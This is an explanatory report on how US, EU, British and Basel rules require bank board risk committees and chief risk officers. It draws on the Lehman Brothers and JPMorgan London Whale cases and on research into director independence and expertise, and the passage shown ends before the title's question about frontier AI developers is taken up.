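# Bank rules on board risk committees and chief risk officers, and whether they could be applied to frontier AI developers

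## Why governments began to regulate how bank boards oversee risk

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, lawmakers and supervisors in the United States, Europe and elsewhere began to regulate how bank directors oversee risk, which they had mostly left to companies. Their rules require a large bank to have a board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee how the whole company manages risk. The bank must also have a chief risk officer (CRO), an executive whose unit measures, limits and reports risk separately from the people who take it. The CRO reports to both the committee and the chief executive. In the United States, the committee requirement comes from section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, and from rules the Federal Reserve issued in 2014.

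Governments began to regulate how bank boards oversee risk because they worried that the people who own and run a bank can profit from risks whose costs fall on others. People now have similar worries about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and rules like those for banks are one possible way to govern them.

### Boards, holding companies and supervisors

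Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company on their behalf. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, but most directors are part-timers with other careers. They therefore hand some of their work to committees, small groups of directors who study one subject and report back to the rest. American public companies normally have committees for audit, pay and nominating directors. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) explains why a bank might want one for risk as well. If a bank mainly makes loans, directors can learn most of what they need to know from its ordinary accounts. A bank with more complex business needs other measures of risk, and checking those takes specialised knowledge and more time than a full board meeting allows.

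A bank holding company, such as JPMorgan Chase, controls one or more banks, often along with other financial businesses like a securities dealer. The American risk committee rules apply mainly to holding companies, so they cover the whole group and not only the part that takes deposits.

Regulation here means writing rules for every bank of a given kind. Supervision is the continuing examination of particular banks by officials who read internal reports, question managers and directors, and press the bank to correct weaknesses, often in confidence. The Federal Reserve does both for bank holding companies. A rule can require a bank to have a risk committee, but only an examiner is likely to find out whether its members ask hard questions.

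### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a bank has 100 to lend, with 5 from shareholders (the bank's equity) and 95 from depositors, whose money a public fund insures in full. This example ignores interest on deposits and insurance fees. The bank can make safe loans that will certainly be worth 102, or risky loans with an even chance of ending up worth 112 or 84. Shareholders keep whatever remains after depositors get their 95 back, and because their liability is limited, they never have to pay in more.

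| | Loans end at | Depositors get | Shareholders keep | Insurance fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe book | 102 | 95 | 7 | 0 |
| Risky book, good outcome | 112 | 95 | 17 | 0 |
| Risky book, bad outcome | 84 | 95 | 0 | 11 |
| Risky book, on average | 98 | 95 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

The risky book is the worse investment, since it turns 100 into 98 on average. Shareholders should still want it, because it leaves them with 8.5 on average instead of 7. The insurance fund bears the cost. Depositors have no reason to object, since they get their money either way.

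The less shareholders have to lose, the stronger the temptation. If they had put up 20 of the 100, the safe book would leave them with 22 and the risky one with 32 or 4, an average of 18, so they would choose safety. This is the basic case for making banks hold more equity. But suppose past losses have cut the original bank's loans to 96 and its equity to 1. A safe gain of 2 would leave shareholders with 3. The same gamble as before, to gain 12 or lose 16, would leave them with 13 or nothing, an average of 6.5. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Owners' incentives are therefore worst when a bank is closest to failing.

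Banks pay for their deposit insurance, which in the United States normally covers up to $250,000. But the law professor David Wishnick notes in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) that large banks may not always pay fees that match the losses they can be expected to cause. He adds two other ways shareholders avoid costs. First, central banks lend to troubled banks in a crisis, which amounts to a subsidy, and the largest banks benefit most. Second, trouble at one bank spreads to others. A run on one bank makes depositors doubt other banks, and a bank that has to sell assets quickly drives down the price of similar assets elsewhere. Lenders then cut credit to one another. This second kind of damage would occur even without deposit insurance.

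Banks also have reasons not to gamble. Owners of a profitable bank would lose its future profits if it failed, and managers may be more cautious than owners because their jobs are at stake. But the arithmetic shows that a board can serve its shareholders faithfully and still approve risks that are bad for everyone else.

### Three lines and a risk appetite

Banks commonly divide the work of controlling risk into "three lines". Traders and lenders take risks and are responsible for managing them. An independent risk unit, under the CRO, checks what they do. Internal auditors check both groups.

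The board's job is to decide how much risk is acceptable overall. Its written statement of how much risk of each kind the bank will accept is called the bank's risk appetite, and managers turn it into limits for each business. Bank directors were still working out how to define the term after the crisis. *Risk governance in a new era* (2009), a record of their discussions, defines it broadly as how much total risk an institution is willing to take. Lehman Brothers, the New York investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, expressed its risk appetite as a sum of money. Such a limit restrains a bank only if someone refuses to raise it when the business outgrows it. A presentation to Lehman's board on the 2008 financial plan proposed raising the limit from $3.5 billion to at least $4 billion.

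### What the post-mortems found

Supervisors started looking for lessons before the crisis was over. For the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), officials from five countries reviewed eleven of the largest banking and securities firms in the autumn of 2007. Most of the losses to that point came from securities tied to American subprime mortgages. Some firms had chosen to keep large amounts of "super-senior" tranches, the slices supposed to be the last to take losses, without understanding their risks. Managers at the firms that avoided such trouble shared information across businesses, used several risk measures together and were disciplined in valuing hard-to-sell assets. In its covering letter, the group wrote about managers and said almost nothing about directors.

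For *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the Senior Supervisors Group, which by then covered seven countries, asked twenty global institutions to grade their own practices against published recommendations. The firms generally reported that they complied, fully or partly, with most of them. After reviewing the answers and interviewing fifteen of the firms again, the supervisors judged the grades too generous. They found, among other problems, that some boards and senior managers had failed to set, measure and keep to an acceptable level of risk, and that firms had given "status and influence" to risk takers at the expense of independent risk managers. The group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010) followed up on two weaknesses that the group considered key, one of which was the lack of a working risk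 appetite.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, gave the best-known verdict. It blamed "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many systemically important institutions, as quoted by Stulz and colleagues. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, before the commission reported in 2011, although writers often cite the commission's finding as the reason for the new rules. Legislators had already made up their minds. At a Senate hearing in 2009, according to Wishnick, Jack Reed described banks as "incapable" of monitoring risk because their governance was broken, and Jim Bunning, from the other party, wanted to hold directors accountable.

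These verdicts deserve some caution because the supervisors were judging firms they had themselves supervised, and blaming boards was more comfortable for them than some alternatives. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Toward Effective Governance of Financial Institutions* (2012) faults boards for failing to grasp the risks their institutions had taken on, but also regulators for missing the danger in whole classes of products, including subprime mortgages. A more serious problem is that knowing oversight was bad is not enough to know how to improve it. Stulz and colleagues know of no scientific evidence from that time that forcing a bank to create a risk committee would help either its owners or the financial system. Many large and complex banks already had one.

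### Lehman's Finance and Risk Committee

Lehman Brothers' *Proxy Statement* (2007), the document sent to shareholders before they vote on directors, gives the names and careers of the five members of the board's risk committee. Henry Kaufman, its 79-year-old chairman, was an economist who had overseen research at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. The other members were John Akers, who had retired from IBM in 1993; Roger Berlind, a theatrical producer; Marsha Johnson Evans, a retired rear admiral and former head of the American Red Cross; and Roland Hernandez, who had run the Spanish-language broadcaster Telemundo. Lehman's board classed all five as independent under stock exchange rules. In the 2006 financial year the risk committee met twice, while the audit committee met ten times and the pay committee eight.

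Lehman's risk committee also met only twice in 2007, Minow (2008) told Congress in *Hearing on the Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers*. Nell Minow edited The Corporate Library, a firm that graded boards, and she described Lehman's directors as too old, too long in their seats and out of touch with how the industry had changed. Her firm had criticized the board before the collapse, grading it D from June 2004, though it did not lower the grade to F until September 2008. But she also told Wood, in *Risk committees under scrutiny after Lehman collapse*, that Lehman's board practices were not very different from those of other banks her firm covered. If so, those practices alone are unlikely to explain why Lehman failed and others survived.

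Lehman Brothers' *Minutes of the Finance and Risk Committee* (2008) record a meeting on 29 January 2008, the committee's first since 11 September 2007. Credit markets had worsened during those four months. The members backed a 13% rise in the dividend and a plan to buy back up to 100 million of Lehman's own shares, partly to offset shares awarded to staff. Both measures reduce equity, the cushion that stood at 5 in the example above. Managers then reported that the balance sheet had kept growing in almost every business, and that hard-to-value assets, mostly mortgages, made up a larger share of it. The directors asked about the quality of the assets and how the firm valued them. Last, the executive Christopher O'Meara "discussed" an increase in the risk appetite limit. The minutes record no questions about the increase and no vote on it. Minutes are terse, and somebody may have objected aloud,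 but there was little time for discussion. The committee had convened at ten, and the full board was due to meet at noon, according to the agenda for Lehman Brothers' *Board of Directors Meeting* (2008).

Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, concluded that the firm's leaders "chose to disregard indications" from its own systems that it was taking excessive risk, Wishnick reports. Valukas later told a congressional hearing that Lehman raised its risk limits when it kept exceeding them, according to Courthouse News.

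Lehman is an imperfect match for the worked example. It relied heavily on money markets for funding, and the government let it fail, so the public was harmed mainly by the panic that followed. Even so, its directors may not have betrayed their shareholders. Wishnick finds it hard to say whether the firm's late bets went against shareholders' interests, because a drastic bet may be the only kind that can pay off for a firm already facing failure. He also thinks that directors at the largest banks may have met the low legal standard for risk oversight in Delaware, whose courts set much of American company law.

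### Two bills with different purposes

Congress had two versions of a risk committee requirement, each based on a different explanation of what had gone wrong. Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell saw shareholders as the victims. Their Shareholder Bill of Rights Act would have required public companies in every industry to have a risk committee, and would have given shareholders more control. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, would have written the rules.

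Senator Christopher Dodd's Restoring American Financial Stability Act limited the requirement to large financial institutions and grouped it with other controls on financial risk-taking. Dodd wanted a new Agency for Financial Stability to write the rules. The Dodd-Frank Act kept most of this plan but gave the task to the Federal Reserve, which is concerned with the soundness of banks and of the financial system as a whole.

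In the worked example, a committee that exists to protect shareholders should approve the risky book when equity is 5 and press for it when equity is 1, while one that exists to protect the financial system should refuse it in both cases. Stronger shareholder rights, which Minow also recommended to Congress after Lehman's collapse, would not reduce this conflict and could make it worse.

Stulz and colleagues describe one situation in which a compulsory risk committee that serves the shareholders also makes the bank safer. It arises when managers want more risk than even the shareholders would accept and are too entrenched for the board to restrain them. Otherwise, they see no reason to expect the committee to reduce risk, because directors who trust their risk measures may sensibly decide to take more. Lehman's history is consistent with executives overriding their own limits at the shareholders'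 expense, but also with a firm near failure making the bets its shareholders would have wanted. Congress legislated as if the public was the party that needed protection, but it still let shareholders choose the directors who sit on the committee.

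## What the law requires of a board risk committee

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act makes a risk committee responsible for overseeing risk management across the whole company and requires at least one member to have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. It lets the Federal Reserve decide how many members must be independent directors, and it does not mention a chief risk officer. Nearly all the detail comes from Regulation YY, the Federal Reserve's rules for carrying out section 165.

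### Which companies need a committee

Section 165(h) originally covered listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets. In its 2014 rules, the Federal Reserve also required groups with at least $50 billion to appoint a CRO, relying on a broader power in section 165 to set risk-management standards. To ease the burden on smaller banks, Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018. The Federal Reserve amended Regulation YY to match in 2019. The committee and CRO requirements now both apply only to groups with at least $50 billion.

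The 2018 Act exempted groups with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets from the other enhanced prudential standards, such as stricter rules on capital and stress testing, but kept the risk committee requirement. Lawmakers may have thought the committee especially useful, but it also costs a bank much less than holding more capital.

A banking group has about two years to comply with the Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2014), as amended in 2019, after its average assets reach $50 billion. Further duties begin at $100 billion, and the group has about one year to meet them, according to *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014) in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal rules. A group that shrinks must keep complying until its assets have been below the threshold for four quarters in a row.

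The Federal Reserve had not changed these thresholds by early December 2026, but it was preparing to raise some of them. In October, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that banks would have to be bigger before tougher standards applied. Officials were considering raising the threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion, and a higher threshold from $700 billion to about $1 trillion, according to a Reuters report retold in 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that it was developing a proposal that would update fixed-dollar thresholds in rules it issues alone and adjust them every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

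The reported figures do not include a replacement for the $50 billion threshold. Congress wrote that number into section 165(h), so the Federal Reserve cannot raise it for listed companies without Congress. The Fed chose the CRO threshold itself, so it could probably raise that one. Raising the $100 billion threshold to $150 billion would matter less here, since a group with $120 billion in assets would still need a committee and a CRO and would at most escape some liquidity duties.

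### The committee's duties

Under Regulation YY, the committee's two main tasks are to approve and periodically review the company's risk-management policies, and to oversee how its risk-management framework works in practice. Both tasks cover the group's operations worldwide, so the committee must consider a trading business in London as well as the American bank.

The framework consists of the policies, the people responsible for them, and the systems that show whether anyone is following them. It must include ways to

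- identify and report risks and weaknesses, including new kinds of risk, and deal with them promptly;
- make particular managers and employees responsible for managing risk;
- keep the risk unit independent; and
- connect risk management to the company's goals and to how it pays people.

Managers build and run the risk management framework, and the CRO oversees much of that work. The framework must suit the company's size, complexity and activities, which gives examiners considerable discretion to decide whether it is good enough.

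Regulation YY also governs how the committee works. The full board must approve its written charter, and the committee must report directly to the board. It must meet at least once a quarter, and more often if needed. It must also receive and review a report from the CRO at least once a quarter, and the CRO must tell it about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management. The committee must fully document its proceedings, including its decisions. Its chair must meet independence tests, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

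Finally, risk must be the committee's "sole and exclusive function", so the board cannot give the job to a committee with other duties. The risk committee's members may still serve on other committees.

Lehman's Finance and Risk Committee met twice a year and also dealt with dividends and share buybacks. It would not have met several of these requirements, had they existed and applied to Lehman. A committee that dealt only with risk would at least have had more time to consider the risk appetite limit.

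The duty to keep records might have made less difference, because it covers risk-management decisions and Lehman's directors took no recorded vote on raising the limit. Regulation YY does not expressly require such a vote. If the company's policies let managers raise a limit and tell the directors afterwards, the minutes may contain no decision to examine. The charter and the policies therefore matter a great deal, because they determine which decisions must come before the committee.

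### Liquidity

Banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets have more specific duties concerning liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot pay what it owes on time, or that others will think it cannot. A bank with good assets can still fail this way if depositors want their money before it can sell those assets.

Regulation YY divides the work between the board, the committee and senior managers. At least once a year, the full board must approve how much liquidity risk the company may take. At least twice a year, it must review information from managers to check whether the company is staying within that level. Managers set detailed limits, approve the assumptions behind stress tests, and report to the board or the committee at least quarterly. They must also approve any new business line or product before it starts, after considering whether its liquidity risk fits the level the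 board has approved.

At least once a year, the committee must approve the contingency funding plan, which sets out how the company would find cash in an emergency. It must also approve any major revision before managers put it into effect. The plan must identify what could go wrong and which sources of money would still be available, name the team that would take charge, and list early warning signs. The company must test the plan, including by running simulations and checking that it can use the backup sources of money.

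At least once a year, a group independent of the people who raise the company's funds must review how the company manages liquidity. It reports serious problems in writing to the board or the risk committee. The committee also receives the documents that explain how managers project future cash flows. Directors can use these reports and documents to ask specific questions, such as whether an expected buyer for the bank's bonds would still buy them during a panic.

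### Overseeing risk and choosing how much to take

Regulation YY deals mostly with how a company manages risk, rather than how much risk it takes. The CRO oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits, and the committee approves the policies behind them, but the provisions on the committee and the CRO do not cap those limits.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example, with equity of 5, wants to make the risky loans. Its committee can meet its duties if the bank has a policy on such loans, a limit high enough to allow them, independent staff who monitor the limit, and a CRO who reports the results. The committee could also object and persuade the board to refuse the loans. Regulation YY gives it an opportunity to do so but does not specify whose losses should count most.

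Other rules restrain risk more directly. Capital requirements, for example, give shareholders more to lose. But such rules depend on officials being able to measure the risk, and they can miss dangers that people inside the bank understand better. Risk committees are supposed to help with those dangers.

Directors should arguably stay out of everyday decisions about risk. They meet too seldom to approve each large loan, and a committee that chose the loans would later be judging its own choices. But somebody still has to decide how much risk the bank takes in total. Regulation YY clearly assigns that decision to the full board for liquidity risk at groups with more than $100 billion in assets. Its provisions on the risk committee do not require a statement of risk appetite covering other risks.

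Risk committees also differ from audit committees, which oversee the company's accounts and its internal and outside auditors. An audit committee might ask whether a bank has valued its mortgage securities correctly at the end of the year. A risk committee should ask how much the bank would lose if house prices then fell by a fifth, which accurate accounts do not show.

In practice, the work of audit and risk committees overlaps. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to discuss policies on assessing and managing risk, so at a company without a risk committee, much of this work falls to directors who are already busy with the accounts. Internal auditors check the risk unit, so an audit committee may learn that a bank's risk reports are unreliable before the risk committee does. The two committees therefore need to talk to each other.

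### Foreign banks in the United States

A foreign bank's risk committee at home may be capable but pay little attention to the bank's American business. The Federal Reserve's requirements for addressing this depend on the size of the bank's US assets. eCFR's *Risk-management and risk-committee requirements for foreign banking organizations* covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets worldwide but less than $100 billion in the United States.

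If such a bank has less than $50 billion in US assets, it only has to certify each year that a committee of its global board oversees risk in its US operations and has at least one member with suitable experience. With $50 billion or more, it needs a US risk committee that meets at least quarterly and a US chief risk officer who works in the country. A bank that operates only through a US holding company must form the committee from that company's board. One that also has US branches can use a committee of its global board instead, and can combine it with the global risk committee.

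The US chief risk officer must also meet regularly with the Federal Reserve, which the corresponding provisions for American groups do not require. If a foreign bank fails to comply, the Federal Reserve can restrict its American business.

### The OCC's heightened standards

Banks inside a holding company often have their own boards. The main supervisor of a bank with a national charter is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. The OCC began asking more of large banks' boards in 2010 and turned its expectations into formal guidelines, known as heightened standards, in 2014 (OCC, 2025).

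The guidelines deal more directly with how much risk a bank takes. *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a bank should have a written statement of its risk appetite and a formal framework that divides duties among the three lines. The board should review and approve both. Guidelines are weaker than regulations, but the law under which the OCC issued these lets it demand a plan from a bank that falls short and issue an order if the bank does not submit the plan or carry it out.

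In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* reports a drop from 31 organizations to five. The counts may differ because one parent company can own several covered banks. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that is highly complex or unusually risky, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

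The OCC mainly argues that uniform standards impose needless work on banks that pose less danger to the financial system. Without them, smaller banks could design frameworks to suit their own businesses, and their directors could spend more time on matters such as strategy. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the existing standards "can be interpreted in almost any way the OCC chooses", which makes it hard for a bank to know when it has done enough. The standards also partly duplicate Regulation YY, and the OCC asked for comments on removing the overlap.

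However, banks with well below $700 billion in assets can do serious damage. Silicon Valley Bank had only about $200 billion when it failed in 2023, and its collapse helped to set off runs elsewhere. The OCC did not supervise it, so its failure did not test the heightened standards, but it suggests that $700 billion is a high threshold. Regulation YY also does not fully replace the standards. Its committee provisions do not require the board to approve a general risk appetite, and it does not cover a national bank without a holding company. The OCC's standards therefore matter more for a bank like Zions, based in Utah, which absorbed its holding company in 2018.

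The OCC says it expects banks that fall outside the standards to keep managing risk well, and those that find their present arrangements useful may do so. But the OCC also asked whether it should turn the standards into ordinary supervisory guidance. If it did, examiners could not formally criticize a bank or take enforcement action against it for failing to follow them, so even the eight largest banks would have more freedom to ignore the standards.

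Comments closed in March 2026. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no final rule on heightened standards. OCC (2026) published a final rule in April that rescinded its related guidelines on recovery planning, under which large banks prepared for severe financial stress.

### Basel, the European Union and Britain

Other governments drew similar conclusions from the crisis but often gave the risk committee a clearer role in deciding how much risk to take. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, updated its principles on bank governance in 2015. It calls for a risk committee at every systemically important bank and strongly recommends one at other banks, depending on their size and complexity. The risk committee should advise the board on risk appetite and oversee how managers apply it. It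 should be separate from the audit committee but may take on related work such as finance, which Regulation YY would not allow.

The Basel principles have no legal force of their own, but countries can write them into law and supervisors can use them to assess banks.

Article 76 of the European Union's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires banks that are significant in size, organization and complexity to have a risk committee. It sets no asset threshold. All members must be non-executive, and they advise the board on the bank's current and future risk appetite and strategy. The full board remains responsible for risk. Supervisors may let a less significant bank combine its risk and audit committees.

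The directive requires the committee to examine whether the prices the bank charges customers reflect the risks, and to propose a remedy if they do not. This check is useful because a bank that lends too cheaply to risky borrowers may look successful for years. The committee must also consider whether the bank's pay incentives take account of risk and of how long profits take to appear. A directive binds member states, which must write its requirements into national law, and banks must then obey that law.

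Britain began with recommendations in 2009, when the Walker Review, a study of bank governance that the government commissioned from the banker David Walker, proposed that the largest listed banks and life insurers set up risk committees separate from their audit committees. Walker wanted the committee to advise on future strategy as well as present risks. Before a large acquisition, it would make sure that someone had examined the risks and told the board how the deal would affect the company's risk appetite. This addressed a real failure, since Royal Bank of Scotland had needed a government rescue a year after it helped to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

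The review was not binding. Britain later adopted the European requirements and kept them in its own rules after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, requires significant banks to have a committee of non-executive directors that advises the board on risk appetite and strategy.

| Rules | Banks covered | Binding? | Who considers how much risk to take |
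|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation YY, United States | Holding companies with at least $50 billion | Yes | Committee approves risk policies; from $100 billion, the board approves the level of liquidity risk |
| OCC heightened standards, United States | Mainly national banks with at least $50 billion; proposed change to $700 billion | Guidelines the OCC can enforce | Board approves a risk appetite statement |
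| Basel principles, international | Systemically important banks; recommended for others | No | Committee advises the board on risk appetite |
| Capital Requirements Directive, European Union | Significant banks | Yes, through national law | Committee advises the board on risk appetite and strategy |
| Prudential Regulation Authority rules, Britain | Significant banks | Yes | Committee advises the board on risk appetite and strategy |

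## Who may sit on the committee: independence and expertise

Regulation YY leaves companies mostly free to choose who sits on the risk committee. It requires only an independent chair and at least one member with experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The same person can meet both requirements.

### Independence

Under the eCFR text, the chair must not be an officer or employee of the company, or have been one in the previous three years. The chair also must not be an immediate family member of anyone who is an executive officer or was one in that period. The chair must count as an independent director under securities rules, which rely on stock exchanges' definitions. A company with no listed shares must instead satisfy the Federal Reserve that its chair would meet an exchange's independence standards.

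The board of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange can call a director independent only after deciding that the director has no material relationship with the company. Some ties rule a director out automatically. For example, a director is not independent if the company paid them more than $120,000, apart from board fees and pensions, in any twelve-month period within the past three years.

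The Federal Reserve required only the chair to pass these tests, though it could have required more members to do so. The rule for foreign banks is looser still. Wishnick notes that their committees need only one member who has not recently been an executive of the bank or had a family member who was. The Basel Committee recommends a majority of independent members, with an independent chair who does not also chair the board or another committee. In the European Union, no member may be an executive, and under European Banking Authority guidelines most members should be independent at systemically important banks.

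All these tests concentrate on jobs, family and money, which outsiders can check. A director can still pass them after being the chief executive's close friend for decades. American rules set no limit on how long an independent director can serve, whereas the European guidelines presume that a director is no longer independent after 12 years unless the bank can justify an exception. A director can also pass the New York Stock Exchange's automatic tests while running a university or museum that depends on the bank's donations, because those tests do not count charitable gifts as payments. A large shareholding does not disqualify a director either, which matters most where one owner controls the company.

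All five members of Lehman's risk committee were independent under stock exchange rules, although Nell Minow thought they had served too long. Wishnick argues that such rules make directors independent of managers, but not of shareholders' appetite for risk.

EU law has a separate requirement called independence of mind, which applies to every director, including executives. Directors must be able to form their own judgment and challenge the decisions of senior managers. The European guidelines treat this mainly as a matter of behaviour, such as having the courage to question a proposal that all of a director's colleagues support, though they also cover conflicts of interest. Whether a director has independence of mind doesn't depend only on whether they have worked with the chief executive before. Supervisors can't check it from a CV, so they have to rely on interviews, references and the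 candidate's record on other boards. They may discover that a director is timid only after the bank is in trouble.

### Expertise

Section 165(h) refers to experience at "large, complex firms". The Federal Reserve narrowed this to "large, complex financial firms" for American groups and for foreign banks with large US operations, probably because banks face some dangers that other companies rarely do. A manufacturer's risk managers may know a lot about accidents, lawsuits and shortages of parts, but few have had to plan for creditors demanding a large share of the company's money within days. The Federal Reserve kept the broader wording for foreign banks with smaller US operations, which suggests that it wanted specialised experience where a failure would do the most damage.

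The Federal Reserve's 2011 proposal would also have required the expert's experience to suit the bank's size, complexity and activities. According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012), the proposal did not explain in detail who would qualify. The final text drops the requirement that the experience suit the bank, so on its face, a former risk manager from a large insurer could be the only expert at a bank that mainly trades derivatives.

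Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets is considering three people for its committee.

| Candidate | Could chair the committee? | Could be the required expert? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own chief risk officer, who retired two years ago | Not for another year | Yes |
| A university president who has been on the board for 15 years and is a close friend of the chief executive | Yes, if the board finds no material tie to the bank | No |
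| The retired head of risk at a large oil company | Yes | No, but probably yes under the wording of section 165(h) |

The bank could comply by appointing the university president as chair and its own former CRO as the expert. The only member able to spot a technical flaw in the bank's risk limits would then be the person who had overseen them. The oil executive might well ask better questions than either of the others, but a committee of only the oil executive and the university president would not comply.

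### JPMorgan's London loss

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, and it later paid more than $1 billion in fines for poor risk monitoring. The trades were made by its Chief Investment Office, which invested more than $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Bruno Iksil, a trader whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale, had been buying credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. The office's holdings of these derivatives grew more than tenfold during 2011, to $51 billion. *Board to Death* (Kress, 2018) reports that when the derivatives lost value, Iksil bought more, and breached the bank's risk limits over 300 times.

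JPMorgan already had a risk committee and a CRO. James Crown, the committee's chair, ran his family's investment company and had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. The other two members were David Cote, chief executive of the manufacturer Honeywell, and Ellen Futter, president of the American Museum of Natural History. None of them worked for the bank. Crown had served for more than a decade on the board of JPMorgan or a bank it absorbed, and American independence rules allow that length of service.

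Regulation YY was not yet in force, but the committee's membership makes it easier to understand why the Federal Reserve changed the wording. Cote had run a large, complex firm and might have met the test in section 165(h). Under Regulation YY's narrower test, JPMorgan would have had to rely on Crown, and it is doubtful that his experience as an investment banker in the early 1980s would have been enough.

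The committee did receive some warnings. Shareholder advocates told Crown in April 2011 that the bank's risk management was weak. The committee received periodic reports on the Chief Investment Office, and managers told the committee when the office breached company-wide limits. The bank's CRO also told the committee that the office had raised an important limit. But the office's managers did not disclose the growing danger when they met the committee on 20 March 2012, and the committee learned about Iksil's positions only after the press reported them in April.

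Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, said that the London office had misinformed senior managers, who had then misinformed the committee. He told senators it was "a little unrealistic" to expect the committee to catch such a problem, Bank Director reported. He had a point, since even a very experienced director could not have examined trades that nobody had described. But the committee could have asked why an office that invested spare deposits needed a higher risk limit. An expert would have been more likely to ask this and to recognize a poor answer, but asking it did not require much expertise.

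In July 2012 JPMorgan added Timothy Flynn, the retired chairman of the accounting firm KPMG International, to the committee. His background was in auditing, so he might not have met the Federal Reserve's later test either. Cote and Futter left the board in 2013 after firms that advise shareholders recommended voting against them. That year the bank appointed Linda Bammann, who had the kind of experience the committee had lacked. She had been the bank's deputy head of risk management until 2005, long enough ago to pass the three-year test.

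### Whether expert directors reduce risk

The best-known evidence on expert directors suggests they may increase risk. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and considerably worse during it.

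An early version of the study, Minton, Taillard and Williamson's *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets between 2003 and 2008. The sample had 193 to 322 firms a year. The researchers counted independent directors as experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job at another company, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. On average, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the firms had no experts among their independent directors.

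The larger banks in the sample were those above its median size, which was only a little over $3 billion. Among them, banks with more experts had less capital relative to their risks before the crisis, although they were no more involved in property lending. Their shares also did worse during the crisis. The link between experts and worse share performance held among the larger banks after the researchers accounted for property loans, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits, but it disappeared across the whole sample.

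The researchers suggested two explanations in a 2011 summary of their work. Experts may understand better than other directors that shareholders gain from risk when somebody else bears part of the losses, or they may be more comfortable with complicated investments.

The experts may not have caused the extra risk. Banks that wanted to take more risk may instead have looked for directors who understood it. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives were choosing experts who would approve their plans, but a board or its shareholders could have wanted both experts and risk. The study also does not directly test the Federal Reserve's rule. It counted accounting professors and hedge fund managers as experts, although they may never have managed risk at a large financial firm, and it did not separate experts on the risk committee from those elsewhere on the board.

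Later studies disagree about the value of financial expertise on bank boards. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. But Mateus, using 72 listed European banks, found that the banks that did better in the crisis had more banking experts as supervisory directors, while banks with more independent directors did worse.

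The studies may disagree partly because they define expertise differently. Minton and colleagues suggest this may explain why two other researchers, who counted directors' years of banking experience, got very different results from theirs. Knowing finance could make directors more willing to take risks, while having worked in a bank could make them better at recognizing bad risks. If so, the Federal Reserve was right to ask for experience of managing risk. But Wishnick warns that risk managers also learn their trade in firms that put shareholders first, and may bring that outlook to the committee.

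Other skills may also matter. *Banking on the Lawyers* (2023) reports that banks with lawyers on their boards took more risk in ordinary times but less in a crisis, and were worth more as a result. The paper attributes this partly to lawyers' practice in critiquing opposing arguments. Regulation YY does not require any committee member to have this skill.

### Directors with too little time

Jeremy Kress, a law professor who used to work for the Federal Reserve, argues that many bank directors are too busy to do the job, and that regulators have overlooked this simpler problem. In 2016, 40% of independent directors at nine of the largest American financial institutions sat on at least three public company boards, compared with 33% across the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At five of the nine, the chair of the risk committee also sat on at least three.

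Research on companies in general suggests that busy directors miss more meetings, are less willing to challenge managers, and neglect one company when another has a crisis. Kress's main example of a busy director is Crown. While Iksil was building his positions in 2011, Crown was helping the food company Sara Lee find a chief executive and split in two. Crown was also the lead independent director of General Dynamics, a defence contractor facing large cuts in military spending.

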